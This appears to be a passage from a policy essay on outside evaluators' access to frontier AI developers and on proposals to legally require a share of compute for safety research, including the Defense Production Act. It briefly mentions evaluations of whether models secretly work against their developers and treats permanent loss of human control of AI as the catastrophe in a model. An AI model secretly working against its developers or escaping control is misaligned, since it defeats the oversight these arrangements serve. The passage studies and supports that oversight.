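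Companies have serious reasons to deny outside evaluators access. Each extra account is one more that a hostile government could steal. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and an evaluator who works with several developers may unintentionally carry know-how between them. A version of the model without refusals could help a malicious user plan a cyberattack. Companies would also need staff to supervise the evaluators, and people with the right experience are busy.

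Developers can manage most of these risks if the group of evaluators is small. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators work through a restricted interface or on site, with temporary accounts and all their activity logged. Developers already have to guard against careless or disloyal employees, and a few dozen outsiders alongside a much larger staff add only slightly to the risk. This argument is weaker if every university group and think tank gets access. Supporters of parity accept that access for the three to five most important organisations might provide most of the benefit.

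### A plan for secure access

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank in London, has tried to turn this argument into a list of risks and precautions. Its paper *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops in late 2025 and consultations with 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and people from frontier laboratories. Google, one of the companies that would have to grant access, helped pay for the project. The paper covers access for evaluation companies and independent researchers but not for government regulators.

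It sorts the dangers into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypass of its safety measures
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

A matrix then gives an indicative severity for each combination of these with six types of access, from sending queries to working on the computing infrastructure, so that precautions can match the access. An evaluator who only sends prompts may need little more than a secure account, while one who works with a model's internals may have to do so on the developer's premises.

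For each danger, Hurel and colleagues propose technical, procedural or contractual measures and assign responsibility to the developer, the evaluator or both. They take most of the principles from ordinary computer security. People should get only the access they need, for a limited time, and everyone should plan as if an attacker will get in. They recommend spreading these practices through common names for levels of access, shared standards for secure access, and a way to revise both as threats change.

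Common rules would probably save time, since each new evaluation now begins with a negotiation over terms. They would also make refusals easier to judge, because a developer that cites "security" would have to explain which of the seven dangers it means and why the listed precautions aren't enough. But the framework doesn't give anyone a right to access, and the severity ratings come from expert judgment rather than a record of past incidents.

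Evaluators also have secrets to protect, because a company that sees their questions could train its next model to answer them well, either deliberately or because the questions ended up in its training data. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that a good arrangement protects both sides, and explores cryptographic methods and special hardware for doing this. Charnock and colleagues note that one technical solution, the secure enclave, requires every party to be online at the same time, and that such tools must become more efficient before they can handle large computations reliably.

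### Promises made in September

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. They might also verify measurements such as the share of compute used for safety. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

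The proposal had been tried on a smaller scale. In February and March 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for a pilot study of the risk from AI agents used inside the companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the danger of its models automating research, and published two versions of the review with an appendix explaining the differences.

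Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not, and rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal authority, whereas METR has only the powers that Anthropic gives it and can take back. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and too close to the people it would check. METR had disclosed that some of its staff had strong social ties to AI company employees and that it worked from Constellation, the Berkeley centre that also helps to select company fellows.

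He is right about the law. The objection about social ties is harder to act on, because almost everyone qualified to inspect a frontier training run has worked with or near people who carry them out. METR's disclosure at least lets readers take those ties into account. An accounting firm would keep staff off jobs where they have such ties, which is possible even in a small field.

On 29 September six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and agreed to partner with an "independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, Formosa Deportiva's repost of a CNBC report. The accord is voluntary. The word "or" also gives companies a lot of freedom, since a firm that reviews paperwork once a year could count as an auditor without ever accessing a model.

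Meanwhile, the companies were negotiating the details. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published seven principles for assessors in September, including one that allows time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. Reuters reported in October that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets.

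### Six people at Anthropic

Anthropic announced METR's appointment on 15 October, 33 days after Amodei's promise. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models.

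METR has strong publication rights for an outside evaluator. Anthropic can't veto its findings on risks, incidents or practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can dispute these in public without revealing the redacted material, so readers would at least know that something was missing and that METR thought it mattered.

Other evaluators at Anthropic have weaker rights. The company is developing three tiers, which cover publication as much as access and don't correspond to AL1 to AL3. Evaluators on the first tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. Those on the second get more information and can publish without approval, though their work may be redacted and they may challenge the redactions. METR is on the third. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on the first and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's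 August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants evaluators to see the unpublished evidence and report their conclusions. This is a good reason to have embedded evaluators, but readers can't check the conclusions themselves, so they depend heavily on the evaluators' independence.

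### Four pilots at OpenAI

OpenAI took 65 days. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire sells tools for examining models' internals.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Some of the announced terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff; no veto over findings; narrow redactions |
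| Anthropic | SecureBio | Chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Approval needed to publish |
| Anthropic | Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Model evaluations and adversarial testing | Anthropic pays |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run; possibly monitoring | METR sets priorities within the selected run |
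| OpenAI | Transluce | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no fee; results on released models only |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | Model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The pilots are much more extensive than an ordinary pre-release test. OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research training data, checkpoints, monitoring records and discussions with staff. Six people working for four months comes to about 500 working days, while the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site, or 18 working days between them. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

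But this isn't what Altman promised. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's work would be less expansive than METR had proposed in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators and thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the White House accord, which OpenAI cites. He also notes that OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Altman's pledge, which he takes as a sign that the company is retreating from it.

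Conversations with staff are the most contested part. Apollo Research may speak only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo Research can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In an NPR report, Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objected that employees are the people who tell evaluators what they have missed. She added that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors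 can ask to speak with other staff.

The rule worries people more because OpenAI recently dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its policies on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right, but employees who believe Balesni will be careful around an assessor whatever the policy allows.

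Most of the pilots let evaluators disclose what they couldn't do. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI approved and which it declined.

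Transluce's agreement is more seriously limited because its staff may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although they will examine at least one. The public will therefore learn only about released models, which outsiders could partly study anyway. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will see them. If the committee does nothing, Transluce can say publicly that restrictions affected its conclusions, but it cannot publish what it found in the internal model.

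### Who pays, and who can end it

Transluce takes no money from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the cost of compute and provides devices and a workspace. This arrangement is sensible because a small non-profit couldn't afford to test frontier models at length, and compute that can be used only for the evaluation is less tempting than a fee. But it also lets OpenAI decide how much testing Transluce can do.

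Anthropic pays Accenture directly and has discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own funds, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture also runs a joint business group with Anthropic. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, and under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator shouldn't depend financially on the company. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, so it may technically meet that criterion, but it could still lose a business partner by publishing something damaging.

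Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down the offer is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make models safer without telling the public much about them.

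Donors are the obvious alternative to developer funding, but they can lose interest, and several also fund safety groups that want stricter rules for developers. If developers paid a levy into a fund that someone else controls, they would finance evaluations without choosing the evaluator. None of the announced arrangements works this way.

The pilots at OpenAI expire automatically. Transluce's lasts six weeks, from early December 2026 to mid-January 2027. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment early in 2027 but haven't settled the details. During the pilot, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for further access. Transluce can take a dispute to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. Most researchers in the earlier schemes have less recourse than this, though both the executives and the committee are part of OpenAI.

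METR's access at Anthropic is meant to be ongoing, but it depends on the company's voluntary commitment. METR's main protection is publicity, since Anthropic would have to explain why six people were no longer working on site. This protection is strongest while the press is interested. A company could also let an arrangement decline without ending it, by answering questions more slowly or moving important work to a system the evaluators can't see. Regular reports on what METR requested and how long it waited would make such a decline visible.

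### Independence by permission

Social media research offers a precedent. In 2020, Facebook (now Meta) worked with outside academics on experiments about how its platforms affected the US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team. In one experiment, the researchers replaced some users' algorithmically ranked feeds with chronological ones. Nobody could have run this experiment at that scale without the company's cooperation, no matter how much computing power they had.

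Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. In a 2023 article in *Science*, *Independence by permission*, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but argued that the project should not become a model for future collaborations. In his view, the academics were independent because Meta permitted it. Meta's staff handled the raw user data, so the academics depended on them to learn what data existed and what questions they could use it to study.

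The academics' defence rests on the terms in their papers. They took no payment from Meta, registered their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, and had the final say over what they wrote. Meta could check the papers for privacy and legal problems but couldn't block them over results it disliked. These terms are good protection against a company that wants to change the findings, but they don't fully meet Wagner's objection, which is about who decides what outsiders can ask and whether there will be another study.

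METR's terms at Anthropic, like the academics' terms, protect findings from a veto, but they also give METR its own access to internal systems. Apollo Research's dependence on selected employees is closer to the situation Wagner described. Evaluators could easily copy one of the academics' protections by publishing their questions and planned tests before their access begins, so that readers could later see which ones the company had narrowed or refused.

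The Meta project was also slow. Its first papers appeared in July 2023, more than two and a half years after the election. An evaluator who took that long would be reporting on a model that its developer had replaced several times.

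## Proposals to require a safety share of compute by national law

The arrangements described so far last only as long as a company, donor or government department wants to continue them. A law could require companies to set compute aside for safety research. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed this for the United States, with a minimum that would rise to a quarter of each company's compute. Neither this proposal nor the others below has become law. Most of the compute set aside would probably go to the companies' own staff.

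### From a third of budgets to a quarter of the chips

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in *Science* that safety and ethical use should get at least a third of AI R&D budgets, according to Gan. These budgets cover salaries as well as chips, and ethical use is broader than safety. But a company that gave them a third of its R&D compute would come close to the later proposal. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic uses roughly 66 percent of its compute for training, research and internal work, and a third of that is 22 percent of the total.

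The AI Futures Project proposes requiring a company to use at least 70 percent of its total compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable. The proposal is mainly meant to slow capability research, and it gives safety researchers more chips partly to put the freed chips to use. The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members' median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030.

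The group spent less than a week on the ideas and calls them tentative. It would start the safety minimum at about 5 percent, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability research. The government would adjust the rules until they produced safety progress without much capability progress, and only then raise the minimum towards 25 percent. By the rough estimate given earlier, Anthropic already uses about 4 percent of its total compute for safety, so the first step would mainly change what the company has to publish.

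By default, companies would publish the results of every job they ran on the safety compute. They would also publish the code, apart from exceptions agreed in advance, such as code that reveals a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors to approve further redactions, and the auditors would make sure these didn't hide any capability progress. A company that used this compute for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The regulator therefore wouldn't have to decide whether each experiment counts as safety research.

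The AI Futures Project points out several weaknesses in its own proposal. If the publication rule is too strict, companies will keep their real production code out of safety experiments, which makes the experiments less relevant. Companies could also get around the customer minimum, for example by selling compute to an outside firm that generates training data and sends it back, or by training on records of customers' conversations. The proposal would ban both.

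Another weakness is that a constant share slows progress most while AI is still relatively weak. The group would rather have the extra time later, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with alignment. In the long term, it therefore prefers a legal limit on the risk each company may create, with several independent assessors judging that risk. But it thinks such a limit would be harder to run well than a constant share, and easier for a hostile government to use against a particular company.

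### Whose researchers would use it

Under this proposal, a company could meet its safety minimum by having its own staff use the compute for safety research or by donating compute to outside safety non-profits. The company would decide how much to donate and presumably to whom. Most companies would probably keep most of the compute, because their own researchers know their systems and do work that can improve their products.

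Even a small donation would be large by outsiders' standards. One percent of Anthropic's compute was worth about $18.5 million a month in the second quarter of 2026. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, that would be enough to rent about 9,300 H100s, almost seven times the number of chips of that generation in the university computers listed for NAIRR. A law could guarantee outsiders some compute by requiring companies to give a tenth of the safety share to an independent body that runs open competitions, but the proposal does not include this requirement.

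The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published 23 recommendations on automated AI research the same month, none of which would make a safety share of compute mandatory. It wants Congress to give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. CAISI could then sign contracts with frontier developers that include compute subsidies for their alignment teams. CAISI would also write voluntary guidelines on how companies should divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment.

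Two of the recommendations could give outsiders compute. Under the first, a consortium of government and industry would build small clusters for testing ways to verify how data centres use their chips, and non-profit teams could use them. A good cluster might cost tens of millions of dollars, and AI and cloud companies would donate much of the hardware. Under the second, which concerns planning law, developers that want faster permits for a data centre would first negotiate benefits with the local community. These could include compute for a nearby university.

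| Proposal | Legal force | Amount | Who would use the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2024 | A public call | A third of AI R&D budgets | Depends on who spends the budget |
| AI Futures Project, safety minimum | Required by government | 5 percent of company compute, later 25 | Company staff, or non-profits if the company donates |
| Institute for Progress, subsidies | Government contracts | Not stated | Company alignment teams |
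| Institute for Progress, test clusters | Voluntary consortium | Possibly tens of millions of dollars | Government, company and non-profit teams working on verification |
| Institute for Progress, data-centre zones | Enforceable local agreements | Negotiated case by case | Local institutions such as universities |

Safety researchers outside the companies would therefore benefit most reliably from the local agreements, although these are the least likely to concern safety. The minimum share involves far more compute but gives outsiders no right to use any of it.

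### Should customers or capability research pay?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a mathematical model that compares two ways of getting more chips for safety research, taking them from customers or from capability research. Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra and wrote the simulation code under Gan's direction, as the paper discloses.

The model covers one company over 18 months, from the point where AI can automate coding to the point where it outperforms top experts. The company's compute doubles every six months. Without regulation, the company puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. A regulator changes the split to minimize the chance of catastrophe, defined as people permanently losing control of AI.

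The regulator has to respect two limits. Customers may lose at most 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about 2.1 average months of service. The regulator also may not delay any level of capability by more than 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the company.

In the model, the value of services is proportional to the square root of the compute behind them, so customers lose the least from the first chips taken. If their share of compute falls from 45 percent to *i* percent, they lose a fraction 1 − √(*i* ÷ 45) of the value of their services. A loss of 11.5 percent gives *i* = 45 × 0.885² = 35.2. With capability research still at 50 percent, safety gets the remaining 14.8 percent, almost three times its original 5 percent.

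Taking chips from capability research, unlike taking them from customers, delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers more time before each dangerous level. In the baseline, a chip taken from capability research reduces the danger 25 percent more than one taken from customers. But customers still lose, because better AI models reach them later. They also wait longer for the end of the 18 months, when, in the model, capability research stops and its chips become available.

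Whether it does less harm to take the safety compute from customers or from capability research depends on what the freed chips can do. If they can serve customers immediately, customers' share rises from 45 to 95 percent when capability research ends. Customers then lose a lot from a delay, so taking the safety compute from them in the first place does less harm. If the freed chips are unsuited to serving customers, customers' share stays at 45 percent and they lose little from a delay. Capability research should then give up some compute as well.

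The two sources cost the same if customers could use 63.5 percent of the company's compute after capability research ends. Customers are the cheaper source only above that threshold. The calculation again assumes that the value of customers' services is proportional to the square root of the compute they use. Raising customers' share from 35.2 to 95 percent increases that value by √(95 ÷ 35.2) − 1, or 64 percent, while raising it to 45 percent increases it by 13 percent. The break-even increase in the baseline is 34 percent, which gives a threshold of 35.2 × 1.343² = 63.5 percent.

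The threshold changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Customers may lose three times as much | 106.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38.2% |

Gan calculates that capability research becomes the cheaper source of safety compute once it uses more than 64 percent of a company's compute. Above 95 percent, it is cheaper whatever the freed chips can do. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not go to serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that extra safety compute there should come from slowing capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and some safety work, so capability research's share could be below 64 percent.

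### Spending most of it early

In the model, timing matters more than the choice of source. Each intervention in this table takes the same 11.5 percent from customers and leaves capability research with half of all compute.

| Rule | Safety's share of compute | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
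| Twelve stages | Over a third at first, down to 5% halfway through the capability gains | 51.0% |

Safety research does more good when it is done early because it reduces every later danger. Customers also give up less, since the company has fewer chips and weaker models at the start. At this budget, letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the 51 percent by less than one percentage point.

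The model adds up the danger in each month to a total hazard *H*, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). Early spending lowers that probability from 75 to 51 percent, which corresponds to *H* falling by roughly half, from 1.39 to 0.71. If the starting probability is 25 percent, the same proportional cut in *H* lowers it to 14 percent.

This seems to conflict with the AI Futures Project, which wants most of the extra time at the end. The disagreement is largely about how quickly safety research becomes more productive. The group expects advanced AI to make late safety work much more valuable, while the baseline model holds the productivity of safety research constant. In the model, safety's share can rise relative to customers' share only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the period, and nobody has measured whether it would.

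### Assumed hazards and the cost of spillover

Gan assumed the hazards in this model rather than estimating them from data. The 75 percent probability comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan then set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the probability to 40 percent, another figure from that example. The fall from 75 to 51 percent therefore follows from these assumptions and is not evidence that a real law would prevent a third of catastrophes.

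The result is especially sensitive to how productive safety research is. If the research is a quarter as productive and the underlying dangers stay the same, the probability without intervention is 97.9 percent, and a constant safety share of 14.5 percent lowers it only to 96.8 percent. If danger continues at full strength after the 18 months, the same rule leaves the probability at 99.3 percent.

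Gan also tests a rule whose shares the regulator must fix before knowing how safety research works. In each of 13 possible cases, the test compares this rule with the best constant rule for a regulator who knew which case was true. In the ten cases without spillover, the fixed rule is at most 0.15 percentage points worse at the baseline budget. In the worst case with spillover, it is 5.9 points worse if the freed chips can serve customers and 4.9 points worse if they can't.

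In this test, spillover means that every five units of safety compute also do the work of one unit of capability research. When nothing else changes, this raises the danger under the fixed rule only slightly, from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. Spillover also brings better models to customers sooner, so they lose less than the limit allows. A regulator who knew this could have moved more compute into safety, and the loss comes from not doing so.

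### Labels, auditors and a test for spillover

Enforcing a minimum share would require better records than companies keep now. Anthropic told investors that it plans its compute as a total rather than by individual workload, and it relied on best-effort labels for its 6 percent estimate. Under a law, companies would have to label every job as customer service, capability research or safety research when it starts, and keep the logs. Even with the extra audits that Dean and Larsen suggest, an error of 6 percentage points may remain. That error would exceed a 5 percent minimum but be tolerable for a 25 percent one.

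Auditors would then have to check that computing jobs labelled as customer service really served customers. The AI Futures Project would give auditors the kind of access a trusted employee has, and thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh. Power meters could help, since training usually draws more power than serving customers and does so in large synchronised peaks. The Institute for Progress warns that nobody knows whether power monitoring would still work against a company that disguised its training runs.

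Meters do little to separate safety research from capability research, because both involve training and running models. The Institute for Progress suspects that a rule allowing a type of training only for alignment might be impossible to verify even in principle. Publishing results avoids some of this problem but doesn't show how many chips the work needed. A company could publish a modest result and claim that it took 10,000 chips for a month, so auditors would need the logs as well.

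Donated compute would be the easiest part to verify, because an auditor would only have to confirm that the non-profit received working chips for the promised number of hours. This is a practical reason for a law to favour donations, apart from any benefit to outsiders.

The AI Futures Project describes an alternative to publication that would test for spillover directly. Auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much the company's best models would gain from it. The government would adjust the minimum accordingly. An auditor could make this estimate by training several small models with and without a new safety method and comparing how much compute each group needs to reach the same score. This would miss benefits that appear only in large models.

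Gan's results suggest testing for spillover first. At the baseline budget, and with freed chips serving customers, the largest loss from a fixed rule would fall from 5.9 points to zero if the regulator knew whether spillover was present. Knowing whether safety research was weak wouldn't reduce that loss at all. The calculation assumes a free and perfect test, which no auditor will have.

### Could the Defense Production Act do it?

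The AI Futures Project believes the US government could make companies slow down almost immediately, but it doesn't name a statute that authorises a safety share. It accepts that Congress may need to approve some of its measures, and that an agency with the power to compel audits may also need approval from Congress.

The Defense Production Act is the strongest candidate among existing laws. It dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct industry for national defence. Its allocation power is the closest match to a compute share. According to Lawfare, the government used it during that war to ration aluminium, copper and other materials between military and civilian production. A president could argue that compute is just as scarce, that uncontrolled AI threatens national security, and that dividing chips between capability and safety research is the same kind of rationing.

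Courts have had little opportunity to test that argument. Jones Walker, a law firm, says the allocation power has been largely untested since the Korean War. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the Act as an important tool for governing AI but recommends updating it. It suggests that the allocation power might be more appropriate in an emergency. A power suited to emergencies is a poor fit for a permanent minimum share.

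Whether an order is legal under the Defense Production Act also depends on what it demands. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms, while the company was refusing to allow the technology's use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that the legal answer depended on exactly what the government was demanding, and that the statute's ambiguities could help either side.

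An order requiring a company to sell chip time to the government would resemble the Act's ordinary use, in which the government buys something and has its order filled first. An order requiring a company to use its chips for its own safety research would be much more unusual, because the government would receive nothing. The publication requirement is harder still to justify, since it concerns information rather than the distribution of a scarce good. The dispute with Anthropic also shows that a president could use the same law to weaken a company's safeguards.

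Recent governments have nevertheless read the Act broadly. In March 2026 the Energy Department used it to make an oil company, Sable Offshore, resume pumping in California, where state regulators had kept its pipeline shut. Dodge and Tucker (2026), in *Trump Wields Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels*, report that a Justice Department opinion had backed such an order days earlier. The opinion shows how the executive branch interprets its powers, but a court could disagree. The order also required a company to produce more, while a safety share would require companies to do less of their main research.

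In January 2024 the government used the Act in a milder way, to collect information from AI companies about frontier development. That September it proposed a permanent reporting rule, but never finalised it, according to the Institute for Progress. A safety share would need at least as much reporting, plus audits.

The Defense Production Act is more promising as a way to buy chips for outside researchers. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2024) argues that the president could use it to acquire GPUs for a public cloud. One part of the Act allows purchases that maintain or expand industrial capacity essential to national defence, and the priority power could move the government's order ahead of other customers'. NAIRR or a similar programme could then allocate the GPUs. The government would still have to pay for them, and buying them wouldn't give researchers access to unreleased models.

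A lasting safety share therefore probably needs new legislation. Congress would have to decide which companies the law covers, what counts as compute, who audits the logs, which results companies may withhold, and how they can appeal. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, could be a starting point. According to the Institute for Progress, it would require developers to report the risks of models they use internally, and to report safety incidents within 72 hours. But even the CREATE AI Act, which has little open opposition, has spent years in Congress, and AI companies would have strong reasons to fight a minimum share.

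### Relabelling, waste and China

Critics can object that companies would relabel capability research as safety research. Publication makes that less profitable, but a company still learns from its own results before anyone else does, and some of its code would stay secret. The AI Futures Project allows for this in its projections by assuming that the safety compute would also advance capabilities as much as another 5 percent of the company's compute would. This doubles the effective share of capability research to 10 percent, which is still far below the 50 percent in Gan's starting point.

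A minimum share could also waste chips. Anthropic would have to use about six times as much of its compute for safety to reach 25 percent, and it may not have enough good experiments or people to supervise them. In Gan's baseline, a fivefold increase in safety's share, from 5 to 25 percent, produces only about 62 percent more safety learning, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the rest grows with the square root of the share. Raising the share gradually would help, as would donating compute to outsiders who have experiments ready but can't afford the chips. AI agents that run experiments themselves could also make a large share easier to use.

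The hardest objection is that American companies would slow down while Chinese ones continued. The Institute for Progress puts the American lead at about eight months and warns that rules enforced only at home could put US companies at a disadvantage. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and methods, so they would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. It also hopes that China might adopt similar rules, and says the United States could speed up again if China didn't. Published safety research would help Chinese companies too, which is partly why the AI Futures Project wouldn't require American companies to publish all their AI research without an international deal.

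Gan's model gives a rough estimate of the delay. If the company gives capability research a constant *x* percent of its compute, it reaches the final level after 12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 ÷ √(*x* ÷ 50)) months.

| Capability research's share | Months to the final level | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18.0 | None |
| 45% | 18.6 | 0.6 months |
| 10% | 28.2 | 10.2 months |
| 5% | 33.1 | 15.1 months |

The full proposal, which leaves 5 percent for capability research, would cause a delay of about 15 months and exceed the model's 12-month limit. With the leak that the AI Futures Project expects, the delay would be about 10 months, slightly less than its estimate of the time China needs to catch up. The safety minimum alone would cause a much shorter delay. Moving another 5 percent of compute from capability research to safety would double safety's share in the model and delay the final level by about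 18 days.
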